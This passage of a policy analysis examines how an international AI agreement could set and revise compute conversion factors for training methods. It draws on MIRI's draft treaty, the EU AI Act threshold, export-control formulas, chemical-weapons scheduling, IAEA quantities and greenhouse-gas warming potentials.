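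Erben and colleagues warn that each regulatory definition encourages designs that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. A developer could alter a highly rated technique just enough to fall outside its definition, although a high default factor for unlisted methods would make this less attractive. A discount for combinations would also let a developer qualify by adding a listed technique that does nothing. Inspectors would need to read the training code to detect this, because records of chip use show how many operations took place but not which techniques they served.

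The table would need new entries whenever new techniques appeared, and old entries would need checking each time the parties raised the ceiling. Erben and colleagues consider it impractical to write a separate rule for every technique, since new approaches can emerge in less than a year. Their objection concerns rules for counting compute, but it is stronger for conversion factors, which also require experiments.

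### A factor measured for each run

The parties could measure complete training recipes, so they wouldn't have to define individual techniques. Before the main run, the developer would compare its planned recipe with the baseline method in small trials and extrapolate the trend to the compute ceiling. The result would include the interactions between the mixture-of-experts design and the synthetic data. Companies already run small experiments to check how their methods scale, so much of the work would be familiar.

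The parties would agree on one protocol and occasionally revise it, but someone would have to approve a new factor for every large run. Small errors in the trials could decide whether a run is lawful. Suppose the imagined recipe shows a gain of 3.0 at 10^21 effective FLOP and 3.6 at 10^22, so the gain grows 1.2× with a tenfold increase in scale. Extended at that rate to 4×10^25, the gain reaches 6.9, and the run is unlawful at 4.2×10^25 effective FLOP. If the gain in the second trial were 3.5, about 3% lower, the extended gain would be 6.1 and the run would be lawful at 3.7×10^25.

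A developer could produce that difference by tuning the larger trial slightly less well, or could run the trials honestly and then improve the recipe before or during the main run. MIRI's draft would help against such late improvements. It requires developers to submit their training code before starting, and officials approve in advance a set of small changes that developers may make along the way. A larger change would require new trials.

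Regulators could also check finished models. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating those that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check could also expose a factor that was too low, though only after the developer had trained a model above the ceiling. It might still deter cheating if developers who were caught faced a penalty or a higher factor on their next run.

### A closed list of approved techniques

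MIRI's draft contains the most developed closed list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The agreement's technical secretariat keeps the list, and monitored runs (those above 10^22 FLOP) may use only techniques on it. The imagined run would exceed the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP regardless of its methods, but a version with a tenth of the training data would use 6×10^23 FLOP and would be eligible.

The developer's government would have to report that smaller run before it began and supply all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would check that the code used only whitelisted techniques. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The secretariat could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

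Mixture-of-experts is common enough that it would probably be on the list from the start. The synthetic data is less certain. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models covers data curation and data generation as well as architectures and training algorithms. If the whitelist followed that definition, the developer would need approval for how the older model generated the text. Prompting a finished model falls outside the definition because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

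A whitelist needs no conversion factors, because the parties can set the raw limit by assuming that every developer will use the most efficient combination on the list. The limit keeps its original meaning as long as the parties add nothing more efficient. Scher and colleagues also see the list as a way to detect forbidden research, since an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had done such research.

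The main decisions are what to put on the first whitelist and whether to add anything later. Article IV of the draft, which creates the whitelist, has no test for admitting a technique. A cautious body could leave the list unchanged for years, but it would then block useful methods along with dangerous ones. To judge whether a proposed addition was harmless, the body would have to estimate how much compute the technique saves, which is the measurement problem the list was meant to avoid.

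Developers could gain efficiency without adding a technique by finding better combinations of approved methods, better settings, or better data. A whitelist that permits "data filtering" would permit any filter, however effective. Inspectors would see the data but might not recognise how valuable it was. Runs below 10^22 FLOP are exempt from the whitelist, so developers could test new methods in them. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 NVIDIA H100 chips could complete a run of that size in about a week. The draft relies on its separate restrictions on research to prevent such tests.

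### Conversion rules already in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft contains two small conversion rules but no efficiency factors. One rule concerns the precision of the arithmetic. AI chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations per second. The draft counts the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number in FP16, a 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

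The draft does not specify how to calculate the equivalent. If it is proportional to the number of bits, a run of 10^24 operations in 32-bit format counts as 2×10^24 FLOP. The same number of 8-bit operations would be equivalent to only 5×10^23 FLOP but would still count as 10^24, because the higher figure applies.

Erben and colleagues would count operations in all formats equally, because a model trained in 32-bit format performs only marginally better than one trained with as many 16-bit operations. But for experimental designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, they suggest that the usual six FLOP per parameter per token could fall to as little as 0.16. This reduction of almost 40× is larger than most estimates of any technique's efficiency gain, and it is based on energy use rather than a count of operations. MIRI's rule would probably not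 allow such a discount.

The other rule converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed with an H100's, which is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility. Because memory matters as well as speed, the draft also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s.

Both rules are much easier to apply than an efficiency factor because officials don't have to train a model to apply them. Nobody disputes the length of a number, and a chip's rated speed is on its data sheet.

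### How export controls rate computers

For decades, governments have used official formulas to compare different kinds of computer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use technology, restricts sales of powerful computers. To do so, it needs a single number that ranks machines with different designs. An AI agreement would need something similar for training methods.

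Until 2006 that number was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, explained CTP's faults in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). CTP was hard to calculate. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to perform in large quantities for multimedia, and so overstated those processors' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also did not distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and were more valuable for military research.

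Officials had considered alternatives since 1999. The simplest was to count processors. More rigorous formulas would have included memory or the speed of the connections between processors. All the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed their own needs and benchmark results. The United States proposed a new control level in April 2005, and the Wassenaar states agreed to the new formula and its levels that December.

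The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only high-precision floating-point operations and multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight:

APP = 0.9 × (peak speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (peak speed of other processors)

The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The states set the limit for computers at 0.75 WT. A vector machine reached that limit at a peak speed of about 0.83 teraflops, and a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 teraflops.

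These weights are official conversion factors for two classes of design. The agency based them on benchmark results and an analysis of applications, and called the 0.3 "a rough approximation" of the relative performance it had observed. It acknowledged that real machines varied widely in efficiency. Two coarse classes were enough because the purpose was to catch a small group of specialised machines, and a purchaser could not easily convert a machine from one class to the other. AI developers, by contrast, can change their methods between one run and the next.

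Changing the formula meant converting every old limit into the new unit. For several of its national limits, the agency found a chip whose CTP matched the old figure, calculated that chip's APP and rounded up. A limit of 6 million theoretical operations per second, roughly an Intel 386, became 0.00001 WT. The agency also found a provision with a figure of 500 million that officials had repeatedly overlooked when raising the main control level. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) removed the last references to CTP from US rules in November 2007. An AI agreement that changed its baseline method would also have to convert every factor and ceiling it had issued.

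After 2006 the states left the weights unchanged and raised the thresholds. The limit for software used to develop or produce computers began at 0.04 WT, based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would make by the end of 2007. It is 24 WT, 600 times as high, in the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's current list, which includes amendments up to 2025. National law could delay a change. The states agreed to raise the limit for computers in December 2009, but the US President did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The report for a further increase in 2015 took about six months, according to Visual Compliance's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

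Applying the formula day to day takes little official judgment. The US agency and its technical advisory committee wrote a guide to the calculation, available to exporters on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls* page. Intel publishes APP values for its processors. Anyone with the specifications can check these values, which would not be true of a developer's claim about a secret training method.

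For AI chips the United States uses another formula, Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or 15,824, the value that MIRI's draft adopts. An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so doing twice as many operations at half the length doesn't raise a chip's TPP. APP would be a poor guide to these chips because it leaves out short-number arithmetic, which is most of what they do. Officials excluded those operations in 2006 as a distortion. APP remains in force for computers, and TPP applies alongside it. Exporters applying for a licence add up the TPP of every chip in the shipment, according to the US rules as CustomsMobile reproduces them.

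In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips that combined high processing performance with fast data transfer to other chips. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers versions with slower data transfer and nearly the same processing performance. In October 2023 *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced those parameters with simpler ones. It dropped the data-transfer condition and covered any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also added a test of performance per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of smaller chips. NVIDIA had complied with the wording of the 2022 rule, and a developer could do the same with a technique table.

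The United States could make that correction within a year because it had adopted the AI chip controls on its own. The Wassenaar states change their common lists only by consensus, so any one of them can block an amendment. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the group has found it much harder to agree on new controls. Several members, including the United States, have instead adopted matching national controls on newer technologies such as quantum computers.

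## Could a technical secretariat set the factors?

A technical secretariat could set conversion factors if the parties gave it staff, computing power and access to developers' methods. International bodies already do similar work for chemicals and nuclear material. Their staff assess the evidence, but member states control most changes, and some official numbers have stayed the same for decades. A body that rated AI methods would have to revise its numbers much faster. It would also hold secrets that are far easier to steal than nuclear material.

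### From submission to official factor

A developer with a new training method would send the secretariat a description, the code and its own trial results. A default factor would apply until staff had rated the method. A high default would encourage developers to submit promptly. With a default of 20 and a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP, the developer could use only 2×10^24 raw FLOP, whereas a rating of 4 would allow 10^25. This incentive works only if the developer admits that the method is new, so inspectors would still have to read training code.

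Staff would then repeat the comparison with the baseline method. They could run the trials on their own chips, watch the developer run them, or pay an outside laboratory. One trial at each of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would use about 1.1×10^23 FLOP in total and cost roughly $110,000, at MIRI's estimate of $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. If staff tried ten settings at each size and ran each trial three times, one rating would cost about $3.3 million. Twenty ratings a year would cost $66 million, not far below the roughly €80 million annual budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A secretariat could therefore afford to test important methods thoroughly, but not every variation developers devised. It would still have to extend its curves about 400-fold, from 10^23 FLOP to the ceiling.

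The secretariat would need a legal right to see the methods. The EU's AI Act is a partial precedent because it lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. Draft rules for these evaluations cover access to interfaces, model weights and source code, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The draft also sets out how the Commission would select and involve independent experts, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Rating a training method would require more than this, because the finished model does not show how much compute its developer saved.

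After the tests, the secretariat would publish a proposed factor with its margin of error, take comments and issue a final value. Member states would then have a fixed period to overrule it. If the value takes effect when they do nothing, the staff effectively decide all routine cases, but if it lapses, any state that can delay agreement can keep the old number.

### The Coalition Technical Body

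MIRI's draft agreement describes the most complete secretariat for AI so far, the Coalition Technical Body. It would have divisions for tracking chips, verifying how operators use them, controlling research, consolidating information and reviewing technical questions, along with administrative and legal staff. A Director-General would head the body for a four-year term, renewable once. An Executive Council would sit above the body, with only two members at first, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that changes to the agreement would need fewer approvals and could happen faster.

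The Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards, and either member of the Executive Council can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either member can veto that approval.

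Suppose researchers discover a method that needs a quarter of the usual compute. The Director-General could cut the prohibition threshold from 10^24 to 2.5×10^23 FLOP the same day. Under conversion factors, the equivalent step would be to give the method a factor of 4. But if Chinese developers relied on the method and American ones did not, China could let the change lapse by withholding its approval. Developers could also wait out the 30 days, a short delay given that training a frontier model typically takes two to six months. The emergency power mainly gives the two governments a month to negotiate while the riskiest runs are on hold. Article III contains no rule on whether the Director-General may reissue a lapsed change.

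American law has a similar device. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that Congress can let an agency issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. It recommends such tools for compute thresholds because outdated definitions of new technologies have sometimes become useless or even counterproductive. The American rule, however, would stay in force while the agency considered the comments.

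The draft gives the Director-General some independence. The council can dismiss a Director-General, but it takes all proactive decisions by consensus, so neither country could dismiss one alone. But either could refuse a second term, which might make a Director-General cautious about upsetting either country as the first term ended. The two council members also pay the regular budget.

The draft would give the body much of the evidence it needs to rate methods. The body would hold the code and data for every monitored run, and a separate article provides for tests of the resulting models. Scher and colleagues expect this to keep the staff "(somewhat) up to date" with any algorithmic progress that the research ban fails to stop. Staff would use the information to adjust thresholds for everyone and to maintain the AI Technique Whitelist. To produce conversion factors, they would also have to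 run the baseline comparisons.

### The European Commission's power over the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act contains the nearest equivalent in existing law. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties on testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. The Commission is a political executive with many other jobs, but its AI Office staff do work like that of a technical secretariat.

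The Commission makes such changes by delegated act, a measure adopted under a power in an existing law. It first consults experts from the member states, then notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. A majority of all members of the Parliament can block the act, as can a qualified majority in the Council, but neither body can amend it. If neither objects, the act takes effect without needing their approval.

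A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office but has no vote on the threshold. It can issue a "qualified alert" about a model, and under Article 51(1)(b) the Commission may then apply the extra duties to that model even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. The panel is still new, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

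The Commission appears not to have used its power to change the threshold by early December 2026, despite long pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

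Legal procedure does not explain the delay. In the meantime, the Parliament and Council amended the AI Act itself through a regulation adopted on 29 May 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had proposed that regulation only the previous November, and a delegated act would have been simpler. Evidently, a quick procedure does not ensure quick action if the institution that controls it has reasons to wait.

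One likely reason is that setting the threshold involves several questions at once. Better algorithms make a model of 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but developers are also training more models of that size than regulators can examine, which is a reason to raise it. A conversion factor measures only how much compute a method saves, so the parties could let the secretariat set it and keep the decision about the ceiling for themselves. The staff would then face fewer political choices, although a factor that halves the compute a company may use would still attract political attention.

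### The Joint Research Centre study

In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues also considered three ways to keep the AI Act's threshold current.

The first was an automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. Such a rule needs little judgment and keeps the threshold closely in line with the industry, but it makes planning difficult for developers and does not account for better algorithms. An automatic rule for conversion factors would be harder to apply. Compute figures for large runs are often public or easy to estimate, but nobody publishes a regularly updated measure of each method's efficiency.

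Another option was to review the threshold on fixed dates once or twice a year, after consulting companies and technical experts. This would allow time for careful study, but developers could plan their training runs around the dates, and methods might change considerably between reviews.

Erben and colleagues tentatively preferred the third option, ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body. Permanent staff could follow trends instead of making isolated assessments, and they would build up knowledge that a committee loses between meetings. They could also share information with regulators in other countries. However, such a body is expensive, and companies might face new obligations at short notice. The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, with an optional extra review after a breakthrough. This schedule is compatible with a permanent body, since its staff could collect evidence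 all year and normally publish changes on set dates.

Developers could manipulate any of these systems by choosing what to disclose and when. Erben and colleagues warn that under ongoing assessment a company could trigger a change that hurt its competitors by revealing a capability it did not plan to release. With conversion factors, a developer could similarly send the secretariat impressive results for a technique that a rival depended on, so that staff would raise the rival's factor. Staff could limit this by choosing which techniques to test and repeating the experiments, but they could do nothing about a method that a developer kept secret.

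Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for their own ablation studies, which remove or replace one component of a method at a time. A secretariat that did this would depend less on developers' figures, but its staff would still have to extrapolate from small runs.

### Adding the Novichok agents to the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine how strictly states must control and declare them. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Moving a chemical onto this list has large practical consequences, as changing a conversion factor would.

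Article XV of the convention lets states change the schedules without amending the treaty itself. Any member can send a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The 41-state Executive Council has 90 days from receipt to recommend adoption or rejection. If it recommends adoption, the change passes unless a member objects within another 90 days. An objection sends the decision to the next session of the full Conference, which can approve the change by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

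No one had changed the schedules in this way before the Novichok case. Novichoks are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The convention already prohibited the attack, because it bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon. But Novichoks were not on the schedules, so the rules on declaring and inspecting listed chemicals did not apply to them.

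In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks. On 14 January 2019, the Executive Council recommended adopting their proposal. The council did not agree to recommend a separate Russian proposal, and Russia objected to the first one within the 90 days. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Russia dropped part of its list, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal.

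Even without an objection, the process can take about a year (90 + 90 + 180 days). If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, a factor that was accurate when a state proposed it would be about three times too low by the time it applied. An AI agreement could shorten the periods, since developers can adjust a planned training run much faster than the chemical industry can change its reporting. The procedure itself seems worth copying because the staff must give their assessment by a deadline, silence counts as consent, and a single objection can delay a change but not block it.

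The OPCW's experts also depended on states for information about Novichoks, a weakness that no voting rule would fix. Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet chemist, had published structures for the agents in 2008, but in 2013 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that it had too little information to comment on their existence or properties. States that knew more had reasons to keep quiet, and developers with efficient training methods would have similar reasons. The convention's general ban limits the damage when a schedule is incomplete. An AI agreement would need a high default factor to limit it, because an unlisted method would otherwise count as no better than the baseline.

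### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement commits it to the timely detection of missing "significant quantities" of nuclear material but gives no figures. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The agency's technical documents set it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency adopted these values in the 1970s with advice from a standing group of experts.

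This arrangement leaves the secretariat with a lot of freedom, since a new figure would not require a treaty amendment. The official figure is still 8 kg of plutonium, although critics have given the secretariat reasons to change it. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg, and the US government later declassified the statement that 4 kg is enough for one device. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could produce a one-kiloton explosion with about 1 kg.

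One argument for keeping the figure is that it describes what a state might need for its first weapon, including material lost as waste, so it should be higher than the amount in an expert's finished bomb. The practical obstacles to changing it are probably just as important. The agency uses significant quantities to decide how often to inspect a facility and how small a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. A lower figure would require more inspections, which member states would have to pay for. It would also reveal how hard the existing goal is to meet. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

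A table of conversion factors could become fixed in the same way. Companies would plan their chip purchases around it, and governments would negotiate ceilings on the assumption that it would not change much. Every correction would then disrupt those plans and ceilings. Delay would do more harm than it does at the IAEA, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not fall several-fold every few years. If the true figure for plutonium is 4 kg, the official one is wrong by a factor of two, and that error will stay the same size. If efficiency improved 3× a year, a conversion factor that started out correct would be wrong by a factor of two after about eight months, and the error would keep growing.

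### Staffing and capture

Few people are qualified for this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that the group critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. They quote the head of an Amazon research laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. By comparison, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

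A secretariat of that size could apply a measurement protocol, but it would struggle to notice deliberately poor tuning. People who had recently worked for a developer would be the most likely to notice it, but many of them would own shares in a former employer or hope to return to the industry. The secretariat could require them to sell their shares and bar them from cases involving the companies they had left. With so few experts available, though, strict rules would exclude many of the best candidates.

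Companies might capture the secretariat, and governments would lobby it on behalf of their own industries, as France and Germany did over the European threshold. Under MIRI's draft, two of the governments with an interest in the factors, the United States and China, would also appoint the Director-General, fund the secretariat and be able to veto decisions. Staff might also become too cautious, because everyone would blame them if a low factor led to a disaster, but few people would learn about a useful model that a high factor had prevented.

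Repeating the measurements would give some protection against all of these. MIRI's draft has the United States and China run separate verification programmes alongside the technical body. Each could independently test a sample of methods and publish its factor next to the official one. If the secretariat rated a method at 4 and both national teams found about 8, the secretariat would have to explain the difference. If only the team from a rival country found 8, the explanation might be political. Duplicate tests would cost more and show the methods to more people.

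### A store of secrets about the best methods

After a few years of rating techniques, the secretariat would have the world's most complete record of which ones save compute and by how much. Each developer would know only its own techniques and those its competitors had published.

A thief could use this record to weaken the agreement. Suppose a country outside it has enough hidden chips for a run of 5×10^24 FLOP. With the baseline method, the run would fall far below a ceiling of 4×10^25 effective FLOP. With a stolen method whose factor is 8, it would reach the ceiling. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal its containers, but an employee may be able to memorize a training technique or write it down in a few lines.

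Even if the secretariat is honest, publishing the factors could reveal too much. If the table listed an architectural change with a factor of 12, every developer would know that the change was worth trying. The secretariat could list changes under code names, or give each developer a confidential factor for its complete recipe. But then other states could not check whether the secretariat had treated a competitor too leniently, and a mistake might go unnoticed for years.

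MIRI's draft has some protections for confidential information. Technical staff review training data under supervision, their access is logged, and inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the facility. Scher and colleagues also cite the IAEA, whose staff have confidentiality obligations and can face criminal penalties for leaks. However, Article X of the draft requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. The Chinese government could therefore receive an American company's training code, and the US government could receive a Chinese company's.

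Disclosing training methods would be less of a problem under MIRI's plan than under a system of conversion factors, because MIRI would ban most research on more efficient training. The United States and China would mainly be exchanging methods that already existed. If an agreement allowed methods to improve, developers would keep creating new secrets, and the most successful developers would have the most to lose by submitting them. Intelligence agencies often follow a rule that nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the division that controls research could borrow such practices. A secretariat that rated methods could apply the same rule to training code and give other governments only the factor, the test results and a general description. Governments would then have to trust the secretariat's staff more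 than the United States and China would have to under MIRI's draft.

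## Could an expert panel with fixed revision dates set them?

An expert panel could estimate conversion factors for well-known training methods. The climate and ozone treaties have based their own conversion factors on scientists' estimates for decades. Under both treaties, governments kept some official values long after scientists had revised them. This usually did little harm, because the scientific values change slowly. Factors for AI methods would change much faster, and independent scientists would know little about methods that companies keep secret.

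### How a panel would work

The parties would write the review dates and the definitions into the agreement, including the baseline method, the tests and the scale at which the factors apply. Some months before each review, the panel would call for evidence. Its members would compare published experiments with developers' submissions, and might pay outside laboratories to fill gaps. They would circulate a draft table, respond to comments and publish a final version with a range for each value. The parties would then adopt a table, which would stay in force until the next review.

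Most members would be researchers with other jobs, so the panel would cost less than a secretariat that tested methods itself, but it would also learn less. The panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could change compute limits on its own authority. Under the climate treaty, by contrast, scientists only estimate the values, and governments decide whether to use them.

### Methane's official value

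The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the main climate treaty, covers several greenhouse gases. To add them up, states convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. UNFCCC's *Common metrics* gives the formula:

M × E = carbon dioxide equivalent

E is the amount of a gas that a country emits, and M is the official multiplier for that gas. The usual multiplier is the global warming potential (GWP), which compares the heat a tonne of the gas traps over a set period, normally 100 years, with the heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. If methane's GWP is 28, a tonne of methane counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Effective compute has the same form, with the baseline method in place of carbon dioxide.

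The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates these values. Its members are governments, but volunteer scientists assess published research and write its reports. Governments approve each report's summary line by line, but they accept the scientific chapters as a whole, including the GWP tables, so they don't bargain over methane's value inside the IPCC. The parties to the climate treaty later adopt a set of values by citing a table in one of the reports.

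| IPCC report | Methane's 100-year GWP | Adopting decision | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 21 | 2/CP.3 (1997) | Kyoto Protocol limits for 2008–2012 |
| Third (2001) | 23 | none | none |
| Fourth (2007) | 25 | 4/CMP.7 (2011) | Kyoto limits from 2013 |
| | | 24/CP.19 (2013) | Developed countries' reports from 2015 |
| Fifth (2013) | 28 | 18/CMA.1 (2018) | Reports under the Paris Agreement |
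| | | 7/CP.27 (2022) | All reports under the UNFCCC by the end of 2024 |
| Sixth (2021) | 27 (29.8 for fossil methane) | none yet | none yet |

The lag between an IPCC report and the first decision to use its values grew from two years to four and then five. In 2002 the parties reaffirmed the 1995 values, although the IPCC had raised methane's value to 23 the year before. In November 2013 they required national reports to use 25, about two months after the IPCC had published 28. The deadline for every state to use 28 came eleven years after the report that introduced it and three years after the IPCC had replaced it.

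These delays mattered little because methane's value rose by only a third between the 1995 and 2013 reports. At 3× a year, AI methods improve by a third in about three months.

Citing a table still left the parties with a choice of values. The 2013 report gave 28 for methane in general and 30 for fossil methane, which adds new carbon to the air when it breaks down. A separate calculation gave 34 because it included the effect of warming on how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. The parties' 2018 decision did not specify which methane value to use, and in 2021 they had to clarify that the fossil value did not apply. An AI panel that published several defensible values for one method would leave the parties with a similar choice, and they would probably argue harder over it.

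### Kyoto's rule on revisions

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement under the climate treaty, set emission limits for industrialised countries. Article 5(3), as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), required both the IPCC's acceptance and the parties' agreement for the original GWPs. It also requires the parties to review the values regularly, but a revision applies only to commitments for a period "adopted subsequent to that revision".

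Suppose a country may emit the equivalent of 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It emits 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 400,000 tonnes of methane. At a GWP of 21, its total is 98.4 million tonnes and it complies. At 28, the total is 101.2 million and the country is in breach, although its emissions are the same. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, compares such a change to moving the net after a player has kicked the ball, in Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?*

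The parties followed the rule when they moved to 25. They chose the new GWPs in December 2011 and adopted the limits for 2013–2020 a year later, so governments knew the multipliers before they committed to the limits. Under the same rule for AI, a revised factor would affect only step ceilings adopted after the revision. The parties would know what each ceiling allowed, at least for listed methods. But if the panel discovered that a method with a factor of 4 really had a gain of 8, developers could keep using twice the intended effective compute until the next step.

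Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target rather than negotiating a national limit. Countries currently report with the 100-year values from the IPCC's 2013 report, or with values from a later report once the parties agree to them. New values therefore don't take effect automatically, although the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute describes the rule as updating the values as the IPCC releases them.

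In 2022, the parties extended the 2013 values to all reporting under the UNFCCC. UNFCCC's *Common metrics used to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence* (2022) commits them only to consider by 2028 whether an update is necessary. It omits firmer wording in an earlier UNFCCC draft, not yet agreed at the time, that would have based any further decision on a later IPCC report. Countries may also report supplementary totals that use other metrics.

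### A value judgement inside the number

The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* points out that the 100-year horizon is a convention. Methane lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere, while much of the emitted carbon dioxide remains for centuries. A longer horizon therefore adds decades in which carbon dioxide is still trapping heat but the methane is gone.

The main rival metric is the global temperature change potential (GTP). It compares how much a tonne of each gas has changed the global temperature at the end of the period, whereas GWP adds up the heat trapped throughout. Burkholder, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2022), in *Summary of Abundances, Lifetimes, ODPs, REs, GWPs, and GTPs*, give these values for non-fossil methane:

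| Metric | Horizon | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of methane |
|---|---|---|
| GWP | 20 years | 79.7 |
| GWP | 100 years | 27 |
| GWP | 500 years | 7.25 |
| GTP | 50 years | 10.4 |
| GTP | 100 years | 4.72 |

The highest value is 17 times the lowest, although all five describe the same gas and draw on the same research. Burkholder and colleagues put the scientific uncertainty in GWPs and GTPs for halogenated gases, such as refrigerants, at typically 30% to 60%. The choice of metric can therefore matter much more than this uncertainty.

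That choice depends on what a government wants to prevent. A government that fears rapid warming in the next few decades has reason to prefer the 20-year GWP, which makes methane cuts very valuable, while one that cares mainly about temperatures a century from now has reason to prefer the 100-year GTP. Economic interests matter too. Brazil, which has one of the world's largest cattle herds, has argued for GTP in the negotiations.

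Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, argue that any single multiplier can mislead when gases have such different lifetimes. Steady methane emissions eventually keep the amount in the air roughly constant, but steady carbon dioxide emissions keep adding to it. Their alternative, GWP*, depends on how a country's emissions have changed over 20 years:

Equivalent emissions = GWP × (4 × emissions now − 3.75 × emissions 20 years ago)

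With a GWP of 28, a country that has emitted one tonne of methane a year for decades is responsible for the equivalent of 7 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A country that emitted none 20 years ago and now emits one tonne is responsible for 112. A country that cut its methane from two tonnes to one over those 20 years gets −98. This describes the effect on temperature better than a fixed multiplier does. But it also favours countries that already had large herds over those building them up, and atmospheric science cannot determine whether that is fair.

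The treaty's scientific advisory body acknowledged in 2011 that nobody had designed GWPs for a particular policy goal, and that other metrics might suit some goals better. It had begun considering the question in 2009. It postponed the matter in 2016 and 2017, and plans to return to it in 2027. GWPs also had a practical advantage because, according to a Kyoto working group, the AWG-KP, nobody had yet published GTP values for all the gases the protocol covered.

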